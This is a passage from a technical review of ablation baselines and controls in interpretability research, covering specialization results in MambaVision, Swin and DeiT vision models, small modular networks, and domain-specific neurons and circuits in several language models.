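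C = (drop under the real ablation) − (drop under the control)

and average the control over ten shuffles. As a second control, they keep each number in its own channel and reverse the sign of about half of them at random.

The tests covered three sizes of MambaVision and two models that have attention but no Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, using 50,000 ImageNet images. The table shows results for a few individual blocks, in percentage points of accuracy.

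| Model and block | Drop, real ablation | Drop, shuffled control | Content effect C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, L2B4 | 1.132 | 1.295 | −0.163 |
| MambaVision-T, L3B3 | 0.232 | 0.042 | +0.190 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.924 | 0.917 | +1.007 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 1 | 9.658 | 5.436 | +4.222 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 0 | 1.356 | 10.105 | −8.749 |

Ablating L2B4, an attention block, caused the largest drop of any single block in MambaVision-T, so it would rank as the most important in a standard analysis. But its shuffled control did at least as much damage. Of the model's 12 blocks, only L3B3, an attention block in the last stage, caused significantly more damage when ablated than its control did, after correction for multiple tests. Each of the two larger versions also had only one such block, again an attention block in the last stage. Averaged over the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the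 content effect had a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points.

In the same test, removing any of six blocks in Swin-T or five in DeiT-Small did more damage than their controls, so the test can detect content effects. But removing a MambaVision block does little damage in the first place, which leaves little room for a content effect. Kousar and Zia therefore divide the typical size of the content effects by the typical size of the damage, which gives 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. MambaVision-T is much like Swin-T on this measure, but it stands out for how little damage it suffers from losing any one block.

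Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered accuracy by 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each block alone. A control that used a different shuffle for each block lowered accuracy by 4.22 points. However, the changes made by real blocks partly point in the same direction and add up, and separate shuffles destroy this alignment. An aligned control, which used one shared shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, lowered accuracy by 7.81 points, leaving a content effect of 12.77 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the real drop was 3.90 points and the aligned control's was 1.80, leaving a content effect of 2.10. Both group effects remained in the two larger versions of the model, but most of the extra damage from removing neighbouring pairs disappeared under an aligned control.

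The group results are strong evidence that the network needs the content these blocks carry, and they show that testing blocks one at a time can miss it. They are weaker evidence that Mamba and attention do different jobs, because the Mamba blocks come first in every stage, which confounds type with position, and the only task is ImageNet classification. Alignment also matters for clusters of neurons, because the neurons in a random group of equal size usually do not vary together the way a cluster's neurons do.

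A matched control can be misleading. In layer 0 of DeiT-Small, the shuffled control did over seven times as much damage as the real ablation, possibly because shuffling can move large values into channels that normally carry small ones. One shuffle is also too few. In the first block of Swin-T, the measured content effect fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten.

Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation, which did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of MambaVision-T's 12 blocks and significantly less in none. They point out that resampling makes a change about √2 times as large as mean ablation does, so it needs its own control that makes a change of the same size.

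### Why a matched control does not rescue zero ablation

A control of this kind does not make zero ablation safe, as Example 1 shows. In that example, h = 4 + a, task A uses the information in a, and task B needs only the constant. Because there is only one unit, the only available control is to reverse the sign of the change. Zero ablation changes h by −(4 + a), so its control takes h to 8 + 2a. Mean ablation changes h by −a, so its control takes h to 4 + 2a.

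| Baseline | Task A: real drop | Task A: control drop | Task A: C | Task B: real drop | Task B: control drop | Task B: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 37.5 | +12.5 |
| Mean | 50 | 0 | +50 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

With mean ablation, the control correctly shows that task A uses the unit's information and task B does not. Zero ablation gives the wrong result on both tasks. On task A, both the lesion and its control move h so far that the network gives the same answer to every input, which hides the effect of losing a. On task B, a large increase in h happens to hurt performance slightly less than a large decrease, and this difference can be mistaken for an effect of losing the unit's information.

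An experiment in the MambaVision study shows the same kind of masking in a trained network. Kousar and Zia tested the network on 384-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones. The average content effect was +0.23 points with reference means computed from 384-pixel images, but −0.005 with means reused from the 224-pixel images. The mismatched means added an irrelevant shift to both the real ablation and the control, which hid the difference between them. For a unit with a large μ, zero is a much worse match than a mean from images of the wrong size.

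### One lesion, two tasks

The controls above compare different lesions on one task, but comparing two tasks under the same lesion can also cancel out generic damage. Béna and Goodman (2025) make this second comparison in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, the final version of their work on networks with two modules. The task is the same as in the earlier version, but each module now has 25 neurons and runs for several time steps. They also use direct ablation instead of searching for the weights that suffice for one digit.

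They measure the link between module m and digit k as a number M(m, k), and rescale it so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. They then compute

Fₘ = M(m, 0) − M(m, 1) and F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

where the two digits and the two modules are both numbered 0 and 1. F is 1 when each module is linked only to its own digit. Suppose a newly trained classifier can read a module's own digit from its activations with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 82%. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.8. If the other module is a mirror image, F is only 0.1, because both modules contain most of the information about both digits.

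This use of a new classifier is called probing and, like their correlation measure, does not replace any activation. For the third measure, ablation, they train one readout to identify both digits from the activations of both modules, then mask all the activations of one module. The article describes this step only as masking, which usually means multiplying by zero. The readout was not trained on masked modules, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. The subtraction in Fₘ removes that part of the damage only if it is the same for both digits.

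All three measures stayed low even above Q = 0.4 and rose sharply only close to the maximum. The formula for this design gives 11% of the possible cross-connections at Q = 0.4, or about 69 of 625 in each direction. This is far more than a module needs to send the one bit that the task requires. Since two of the measures involve no ablation, the choice of baseline cannot explain why specialization looked weak. Probing detects information in a module whether or not the network uses it, but the measures would fail for different reasons, so their agreement is convincing.

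Other results from the same networks limit what we can conclude from a single specialization score. In versions where each module had its own output, one module often determined the final decision while the other supplied context, and Béna and Goodman note that their measures do not capture this division of labour. Specialization also changed during a single run. In networks with many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so lesions at an early and a late time step could give different results for the same module.

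### When a zero lesion supports a claim of modularity

Calling a cluster a module for task A means claiming that task A depends on it and that other tasks do not. Zero ablation is better suited to testing the second claim, because it removes the cluster's constant contribution along with the part that varies between inputs. If the cluster was active on task B's test inputs and zeroing it does not reduce accuracy on task B, the network can do task B without it, though other parts of the network may have compensated.

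A statistically insignificant drop also does not show independence, because the test may be too small to detect a real drop. Kousar and Zia address this by setting a margin of 0.10 points and requiring the whole 90% interval for the average content effect to lie within it. Claiming that task B does not need a cluster requires the same kind of bound on the cross drop, which takes a large test set.

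The claim that task A depends on the cluster needs further evidence that the lesion does more damage than many controls, matched to it in the size of the change and in how the cluster's neurons vary together. This comparison is informative only if μ is small relative to σ in the lesioned units, for the reason Example 1 illustrates. If μ is large, the researcher should repeat the test with mean ablation, because there is little reason to call a cluster the task's module if it supplies only a constant.

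## Neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning under three baselines

Han and colleagues ran their main ablations with counterfactual values on six language models, then repeated them with zero and mean values on one of them. The repeat is useful because it changes only the baseline and keeps the same model, neurons and tasks.

The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Of the 46 tasks, 8 test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and Python code), 9 test physical reasoning and 9 test social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with its own network in the human brain, although many of the tasks have not been tested against brain activity. Each task consists of paired prompts with opposite answers. In a buoyancy pair, for example, a hollow rubber duck dropped into a bath floats, and a heavy iron chain dropped into a swimming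 pool sinks. Han and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a model got both prompts right. They excluded a task for any model that got both prompts right on fewer than 60% of pairs, where chance is 25%.

### From paired prompts to a set of neurons

Qwen2.5-32B, the model they used for the baseline comparison, has about 1.77 million neurons in its MLP blocks. Testing each one separately would take a run per neuron for every prompt, so they estimated all the effects at once with a method called attribution patching. The score of neuron i on one pair is

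attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation on each of the two prompts. L, the model's preference for the right answer, is its score for that answer minus its score for the other prompt's answer. The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation. The product estimates how much L would fall if the neuron took its value from the other prompt, so it is a linear approximation to counterfactual ablation of a single neuron. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

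They computed the scores at the last position of the prompt, summed them over all pairs in a task, and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, all with positive scores. In Qwen2.5-32B, this gives about 1,770 neurons per task.

They then compared the sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In Qwen2.5-32B the figures were 12.4% and 2.6%, or roughly 390 and 90 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size would share about 2 neurons, so even tasks from different domains share many more than chance would give. Some of this excess may come from neurons that influence almost any answer.

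### One task's neurons, another task's accuracy

Han and colleagues ablated the neurons selected for one task during another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not, a ratio of 10.3. All six models showed the pattern, with ratios from 6.1 to 12.3. Formal reasoning had the largest within-domain drop, at 32.0 points, followed by language (20.4), physical reasoning (16.0) and social reasoning (7.9). The difference between within-domain and cross-domain drops was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

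The supplementary tables give slightly different averages, 23.5 and 2.7 points in the breakdown by model. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from weighting. Weighting each domain by its number of task pairs reproduces the 25.9 points, and 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning. Weighting the domains equally would give averages of about 19.1 and 2.4 points, and a ratio of about 8. The supplement also gives the within-domain drop for Qwen2.5-32B as 24.0 points in one table and 18.3 in another, and the second figure matches the unweighted average of the four domains. The finding holds either way, but the headline ratio depends heavily on arithmetic, logic and code.

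### The same neurons under three baselines

The next table compares the baselines on Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points of accuracy. The first cross drop comes from ablating the domain's own neurons during other domains' tasks, and the second comes from ablating other domains' neurons during the domain's own tasks. The differences are subtractions added in this report.

| Domain | Baseline | Within drop | Cross drop (own neurons, other tasks) | Ratio | Difference | Cross drop (other neurons, own tasks) | Ratio |
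|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Counterfactual | 19.6 | 0.4 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 49.0 |
| Language | Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 20.7 |
| Language | Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 28.3 |
| Formal | Counterfactual | 32.9 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 30.2 | 1.5 | 21.9 |
| Formal | Mean | 8.0 | 0.6 | 13.3 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| Formal | Zero | 6.2 | 0.7 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| Physical | Counterfactual | 14.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
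| Physical | Mean | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Physical | Zero | 3.7 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Social | Counterfactual | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Social | Mean | 1.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Social | Zero | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The within drop is larger than the cross drop in all 24 comparisons, under every baseline. Han and colleagues tested each comparison by shuffling the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times, and 23 of the 24 had a p-value of 0.001 or less. The exception was social reasoning under counterfactual ablation, when they ablated other domains' neurons (p = 0.066).

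The sizes of the drops vary greatly with the baseline. For formal reasoning, the within drop is 32.9 points under counterfactual ablation, 8.0 under mean ablation and 6.2 under zero ablation. For physical reasoning, mean ablation lowers accuracy by only 1.8 points, about an eighth of the drop under counterfactual ablation.

The ranking of the domains also changes with the baseline. By ratio, language is the most separate domain under counterfactual and zero ablation, but formal reasoning is under mean ablation. Physical reasoning has a higher ratio than social reasoning under zero ablation (6.2 against 2.5), but their ratios are almost equal under the other baselines. Han and colleagues describe language neurons as the most selective, which is true of the ratio under their preferred baseline but not under mean ablation.

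### Why the swap does more damage

Han and colleagues say counterfactual ablation causes larger drops because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. That push doubled the damage in the toy network, but here the within drops are three to eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under mean ablation, so some further explanation is needed.

One likely reason is that accuracy changes only when L falls below zero. Suppose a model answers ten problems correctly, with L equal to 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12. The selected neurons add 3.4 to L on each problem, and with the alternative prompt's values they would subtract 3.4. If the mean lies halfway between those values, mean ablation lowers L by 3.4 and the model gets one problem wrong, while counterfactual ablation lowers L by 6.8 and the model gets four wrong. Doubling the reduction in L quadruples the drop in accuracy, from 10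 points to 40, because few of the problems started with L near zero. Keeping only the pairs that a model gets right on both prompts probably makes such problems rarer.

These numbers are invented, but they resemble the formal-reasoning drops of 8.0 and 32.9 points. Han and colleagues did not try resample ablation, but the example gives a rough idea of its effect. If half the random draws matched the original values and half matched the alternative ones, the average drop would be 20 points, between the drops for the other two baselines. Real draws would be more varied, and on an arithmetic task most would point to some third answer.

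Zero and mean ablation differ much less. If the selected neurons had large constant activations that their tasks needed, zero ablation should do far more damage than mean ablation. Zero ablation does about twice as much damage for physical reasoning and somewhat more for language, but less for formal and social reasoning. Most of the selected neurons therefore either have small average activations or supply constants the model doesn't need. But Han and colleagues say only that the mean was taken "across a corpus". If that corpus was general text, mean ablation could itself shift activations on arithmetic prompts.

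### Ratios and differences

The ratio of 49.0 for language comes from dividing by a cross drop of 0.4 points, or about 4 answers in 1,000. Before rounding, that drop could have been anything from 0.35 to 0.45, so rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 43 to 56. With the 0.6-point cross drop found under mean ablation, the ratio would have been 33. Nine of the twelve cross drops in the first direction are below one point, so most of the ratios in the table are also sensitive to small changes in the cross drop.

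The ratio can also stay nearly the same when the drops change a lot. For formal reasoning, switching from counterfactual to mean ablation reduces the within drop from 32.9 to 8.0 points and the cross drop from 2.7 to 0.6. Both shrink by a factor of about four, so the ratio changes little, from 12.2 to 13.3, while the difference falls from 30.2 points to 7.4.

The differences give another ranking, with formal reasoning first under counterfactual and mean ablation and language first under zero ablation. But, as in the toy network, the size of a difference depends partly on how much the baseline changes the activations. Differences are more useful for comparing domains under a single baseline, though even then one domain's tasks may have more cases where the model only narrowly prefers its answer.

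In the same study, Han and colleagues varied the share of neurons selected for each task from 0.05% to 5%, repeating the overlap analysis on all six models and the counterfactual ablations on Qwen2.5-32B. The two measures moved in opposite directions as the share changed.

| Neurons selected | Overlap, within-to-cross ratio | Within drop | Cross drop | Drop ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
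| 0.05% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the sets grow, the ratio falls by four fifths and the difference nearly doubles. Han and colleagues conclude that the most specialized neurons rank highest and that larger sets dilute them with shared ones. The increments support this, since going from 0.1% to 1% adds 10.7 points to the within drop and 4.2 to the cross drop, whereas going from 1% to 5% adds 14.0 and 10.4. Ablating the neurons added in the second step therefore does about three quarters as much harm outside their domain as inside it.

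"Distinct sets of neurons" therefore describes the top 0.1% of neurons fairly well, but the top 5% much less well. The statistical test is significant at every threshold, but it shows only that a gap exists. We also don't know how zero or mean ablation would behave with larger sets, because the baseline comparison used only the 0.1% sets on one model.

Han and colleagues do use zero ablation at the 5% level once, to illustrate the effect in free text. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The answer had correct physics but faulty grammar when they set the language neurons to zero, and good grammar but false physics when they set the physical-reasoning neurons to zero. They probably used zero because there is no paired run to supply values once the model starts writing its own answer. The example covers only one question,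 and counterfactual ablation at this threshold lowers scores on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points on average.

### The case for the swap

Han and colleagues prefer counterfactual ablation because it gives each neuron a value that occurs naturally, whereas setting a neuron to zero can lower performance for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does. They cite *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), which uses this argument against earlier claims to have found a language network inside a model. Although each counterfactual value occurs naturally, the combination of values comes from two inputs.

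One of those earlier studies selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, then showed that zeroing them harmed the model. Hanna and colleagues object that selecting by the size of a difference tends to pick up a few outlier neurons, whose activations are up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Even storing these neurons' values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance, so the damage may have come from zeroing outliers that every task needs.

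This is a good reason to distrust zero ablation as the only baseline, but it applies less to the neurons in the table. Zeroing them lowers accuracy in other domains by at most 0.7 points, and zeroing other domains' neurons lowers accuracy on a domain's own tasks by at most 1.3 points. These drops should have been much larger if the sets had included outliers that the whole model depends on. Weighting by the gradient may have kept those neurons out. Zero ablation provides some of the best evidence for separation here, because it also removes any constants the selected neurons supply, and the other domains still do almost as well.

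### Selecting and testing with the same swap

The following objections are inferred from the method, and Han and colleagues ran no experiment that tests them. They selected neurons using an approximation to counterfactual ablation, then tested those neurons with counterfactual ablation. The two steps use different tasks, so the procedure isn't outright circular, but the first step still favours neurons on which counterfactual ablation works well. This could explain some of counterfactual ablation's advantage in the table.

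A different baseline would select different neurons. Attribution patching can approximate any ablation if the second term in the brackets is set to the replacement value. An addition problem with two invented neurons, P and R, illustrates how the baseline changes the selection.

| | Neuron P | Neuron R |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the original prompt | 6 | 9 |
| Activation on the alternative prompt | 2 | 9 |
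| Average activation over a corpus | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for counterfactual ablation | 2 | 0 |
| Score for mean ablation | 1 | 2 |
| Score for zero ablation | 3 | 4.5 |

Counterfactual scoring selects P and gives R a score of 0, while mean and zero scoring both rank R first. If verb agreement also depends on R, and R has the same value in both prompts of each agreement pair, then counterfactual scoring leaves R out of both tasks' sets. R then doesn't count towards their overlap, and ablating either set doesn't ablate R.

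This limits what the zero and mean rows can establish. Switching to another baseline fixes the paired-input problem described earlier when it arises during testing, but when it arises during selection, no later test of the selected neurons can reveal it. The zero rows show that the selected neurons supply little that other domains need, but not whether the domains share other neurons that were not selected. To find out, one could select neurons under each of the three baselines and test every set under all three. The published comparison covers only neurons selected under one baseline.

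Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a noun is singular or plural. Swapping "this hat" and "these hats" finds neurons that carry grammatical number, and it isn't surprising that arithmetic doesn't need those neurons. The near-zero cross drop for language is weaker evidence about the neurons that parse a sentence, because the two prompts in a pair usually have almost the same structure. The scores also come only from the last position in the prompt, so they exclude what the model computes at earlier words.

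Three of the four logic tasks have a similar limitation. Their alternative prompt keeps the premises and changes "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" Neurons that compute what follows from the premises may behave the same way on both prompts and so score zero. The remaining neurons could encode the change in the question or the choice of answer.

However, the match between selection and test cannot explain the whole result. The within-domain and cross-domain drops come from the same sets of neurons, so a selection method that only exaggerated damage would not by itself concentrate it inside one domain. The damage also remains concentrated under mean and zero ablation, even though the neurons were not selected using either baseline. The match does cast doubt on the size of the counterfactual drops and on the step from "the distinctions these tasks test are in separate neurons" to "these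 tasks rely on separate neurons".

### The GPT-2 check

Han and colleagues considered whether their datasets, rather than the models, might produce the pattern, so they ran the selection and overlap analysis on GPT-2-small, a much older model with 124 million parameters. They used all 46 tasks without the accuracy filter. GPT-2 got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% of the time on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. The reasoning scores are far below the 25% expected by chance because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts.

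The within-to-cross ratio for overlap was 2.67 in GPT-2, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 in the large models. Most of the structure in GPT-2 came from language. Leaving out the language tasks reduced the ratio to 1.57 (p = 0.05), while leaving out any other domain kept it at 2.70 or higher. The paper concludes that the separation among the reasoning domains depends on a model being able to do the tasks. The difference in means divided by the spread was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, so the paper overstates the gap when it calls the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model.

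The check makes it unlikely that the wording of the prompts alone creates the four groups, and a second control supports this. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, grouping the tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, while grouping them by the similarity of their prompts scored at most 0.39.

Neither control tests the choice of baseline. GPT-2 went through the same counterfactual selection as the large models, so a neuron that supplies a shared constant would score zero in GPT-2 too. A model that gives both prompts the same answer also responds weakly to the difference between them, so its scores may be mostly noise. GPT-2's top 0.1% is only about 37 neurons per task, which makes overlaps erratic. The check includes no ablations, so it cannot show whether the pattern in the accuracy drops would also disappear.

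### Formal and functional circuits in smaller models

Hanna and colleagues compared five formal language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, with five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which box contains an apple. They used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had been instruction-tuned. For each task, they looked for a circuit made of connections between attention heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output.

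They ranked the connections with a refined version of attribution patching, then took the smallest set that could preserve at least 85% of the model's performance on its own. To measure this, they gave every connection outside the circuit its value from a paired, corrupted prompt and computed

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's performance, m_C is the performance with only the circuit left intact and m_∅ is the performance on the corrupted prompt. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it contributes nothing. This tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, whereas ablating a task's neurons tests whether the model needs them.

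The circuits were small, from 0.71% of all connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about coloured objects, and they overlapped little. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 both for pairs of functional tasks and for mixed pairs. By this measure there was no common language module, since the formal circuits were nearly as distinct from one another as from the functional circuits.

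Running one task's circuit on another task gave a different result. Median F was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the two mixed directions. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is small. Ratios are unreliable for values this close to zero, and dividing a same-type median by a mixed one gives anything from 2.2 to 14. But when they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks formed one cluster. The same grouping appeared when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

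Han and colleagues criticize the formal-functional division for putting several kinds of reasoning into one category, and they do find stronger separation with their finer division. Measured separation also depends on the units studied. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP block, and that most of the connections shared by all tasks ran between MLPs. Han and colleagues looked inside the MLP blocks and found that the domains used largely different neurons in the same layers. These findings are compatible because two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. A researcher who ablated whole blocks would probably find the tasks much less separate, whatever the baseline.

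Circuits made of whole components took up about 25% of the model on average, and neuron circuits were closer to that size than to the few percent needed for circuits made of connections. Preserving 85% of the performance on a task therefore takes far more than 0.1% of the neurons. The two studies define neurons differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the top 0.1% is best understood as only the most influential of the neurons a task depends on.

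The two studies also share a limitation, because Hanna and colleagues likewise used paired prompts both to select circuits and to test them. In their test, everything outside the circuit still carries the information that the two prompts share, such as that the text is English or that a verb should come next. A circuit can therefore score well without the parts that supply this information, and those parts do not count towards any overlap.

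They tried to check whether a shared need for language was inflating the overlap between formal and functional tasks by using two tasks without sentences. One was arithmetic in symbols, tested only in Llama-3 8B, and the other was repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, close to the 0.11 for functional tasks posed in English. This suggests that the English wording adds little to the measured overlap, but the result would be the same if the shared language processing were constant within each pair, because the swap would then have left it out of the circuits.

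## Task circuits and agreement units under zero and mean ablation

Han and colleagues compared baselines on one model and one kind of unit. Li and Subramani compared zero and mean ablation on five smaller models, using both single neurons and whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks). Their results let us compare the effect of changing the baseline with that of changing the unit.

The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, which contain school science questions.

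### Building a circuit from a thousand examples

Li and Subramani first found a small circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. To find each one, they paired the example with a corrupted version that has a different answer, scored every part of the model, and kept the highest-scoring 10%. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these small circuits.

They used two scoring methods, both variants of attribution patching. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points on the path from one input to the other, because a single gradient can be close to zero even at a part that matters. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with an estimate from a modified backward pass. The two methods give quite different circuits. Their component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while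 the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks averaged 0.56.

To test whether a task depends on its circuit, Li and Subramani compared the circuit with a control made of the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random from the rest of the model.

necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

The specificity gap has no such control, and neuron circuits range from hundreds to thousands of neurons, so the gap for a single task could partly reflect the sizes of the circuits. The average over all six tasks avoids this problem. It adds each circuit's damage to its own task and subtracts that circuit's average damage to the other tasks, so a large circuit that harms every task equally contributes nothing.

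### Components against neurons

The table gives the specificity gap averaged over the five models and six tasks, in percentage points of accuracy. The last column is the correlation between the accuracy drops under the two baselines, across all 180 combinations of model, circuit and tested task.

| Units | Scoring method | Gap, zero | Gap, mean | Change | Correlation of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
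| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | +0.9 | 0.97 |
| Components | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | +1.5 | 0.97 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | +6.7 | 0.86 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | +3.9 | 0.80 |

Moving from components to neurons raises the EAP-IG gap by 28.7 points under zero ablation and 34.5 under mean ablation. For RelP, the increases are 21.4 and 23.8 points. Switching between zero and mean ablation changes each average gap by at most 6.7 points. Under either baseline, a researcher would conclude from components alone that these tasks share their machinery, but from neurons alone that they mostly do not.

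The pattern does not hold in every model. For Gemma 2 2B with RelP, the gap under zero ablation is 13.1 points for components and 17.9 for neurons. Mean ablation raises the neuron gap to 29.3 points, so in this case the baseline affects the gap more than the unit does.

### Why whole components look shared

The component circuits contain most of each model's MLP blocks, so ablating any of these circuits removes much of the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for individual addition problems contain all 28 blocks, and those for ARC Challenge contain 17 on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits contain 20 to 24 of the 26 blocks on average, depending on the task.

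This makes the near-zero gaps less surprising. If losing most of the MLP blocks drives accuracy on every task close to its floor, ablating a task's own circuit cannot lower accuracy much more than ablating another task's. It could also explain the correlation of 0.97. When accuracy falls to the floor under both baselines, each drop equals the intact accuracy minus the floor, so the two drops match. The control also cannot have the same mix of parts as the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B, because that circuit includes every MLP block.

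Li and Subramani ran another test that removes less of the model. They compared task circuits in pairs, keeping only the components that appeared in the circuit for every example of a task. They then zeroed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception, because zeroing its components removed 95% of its own accuracy but an average of 25% of accuracy on the other tasks. This is better evidence that most components are not specific to one task, although it comes from zero ablation alone.

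The mean-ablation results also suggest that the tasks sharing the MLP blocks need information that varies in them. If every task needed only a constant from these blocks, restoring their averages would have undone much of the damage from zero ablation. But the drops were similar under both baselines, and the average necessity of EAP-IG component circuits rose slightly under mean ablation, from 0.56 to 0.59.

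Moving from components to neurons therefore changes the amount removed as well as the size of the unit. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,242 of about 240,000 neurons, or 0.9%. Removing so few neurons makes it possible for performance to fall more on one task than on another.

Li and Subramani repeated the zero ablations on this model with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. The average gap, as a percentage of intact accuracy, was 28.3 for feature circuits, 29.7 for neuron circuits and −0.2 for component circuits. About 100 of a layer's roughly 16,000 features are active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), so a feature's value is usually zero. Since the gap for feature circuits was still similar to the gap for neuron circuits, the result suggests that neuron circuits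 do not look specific merely because zero is an unusual value for a neuron.

### Where the neuron score moves

The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the specificity gaps for neuron circuits:

| Model | EAP-IG, zero | EAP-IG, mean | RelP, zero | RelP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.0 | 34.2 | 17.9 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 31.4 | 35.6 | 34.0 | 33.9 |
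| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 32.2 | 17.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 26.4 | 34.4 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.5 | 44.1 | 36.7 | 36.3 |

The gap for Llama 3.2 3B under EAP-IG rises from 19.9 to 32.2 points, while the gap for Qwen3 4B hardly changes. The choice of baseline affects comparisons between models more than it affects the finding that neuron circuits are specific. Under zero ablation with RelP, instruction tuning appears to raise Llama's gap by 10.4 points and Gemma's by 16.1. Under mean ablation, these differences shrink to 1.3 and 4.6 points. A researcher who used only zero ablation might conclude that instruction tuning made the models more modular, when much of the difference depends on the replacement value.

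Li and Subramani report that addition contributed some of the largest changes, with a larger gap under mean ablation in Gemma 2 2B and both Llama models. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing addition's own EAP-IG neurons already reduces its accuracy to zero, so the gap can be larger under mean ablation only if ablating other tasks' neurons reduces addition accuracy less. Zero ablation therefore makes addition look more dependent on the other circuits than mean ablation does, as in the toy task that needed only a constant.

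Li and Subramani's averaging method may strengthen this effect. They used the tested task's own corrupted inputs and computed a separate mean for each unit at each token position. All their addition prompts have the form "Compute: 47 + 63 =", so a given position nearly always plays the same role. Mean ablation therefore barely changes a neuron that is always highly active at the equals sign. ARC questions vary in length, so the same position falls on different kinds of words and its mean mixes their activations. The same averaging rule may thus change activations more on some tasks than on others.

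Two tasks add little to the average gap. The intact Gemma 2 2B gets only 51% on held-out Boolean problems, which is about chance, so ablation has almost no above-chance accuracy to remove. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification leaves accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani examined the same failure with features in Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing the 256 features in the task's circuit did no harm, but zeroing the most important features of each individual sentence sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between sentences.

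Neuron circuits in general leave out most of the neurons that matter on a given example. Under EAP-IG, a task's neuron circuit covers a median of only 3.9% of the neurons in an individual example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for components. The large gaps still show that the recurring neurons are specific.

### How drops can correlate while the score shifts

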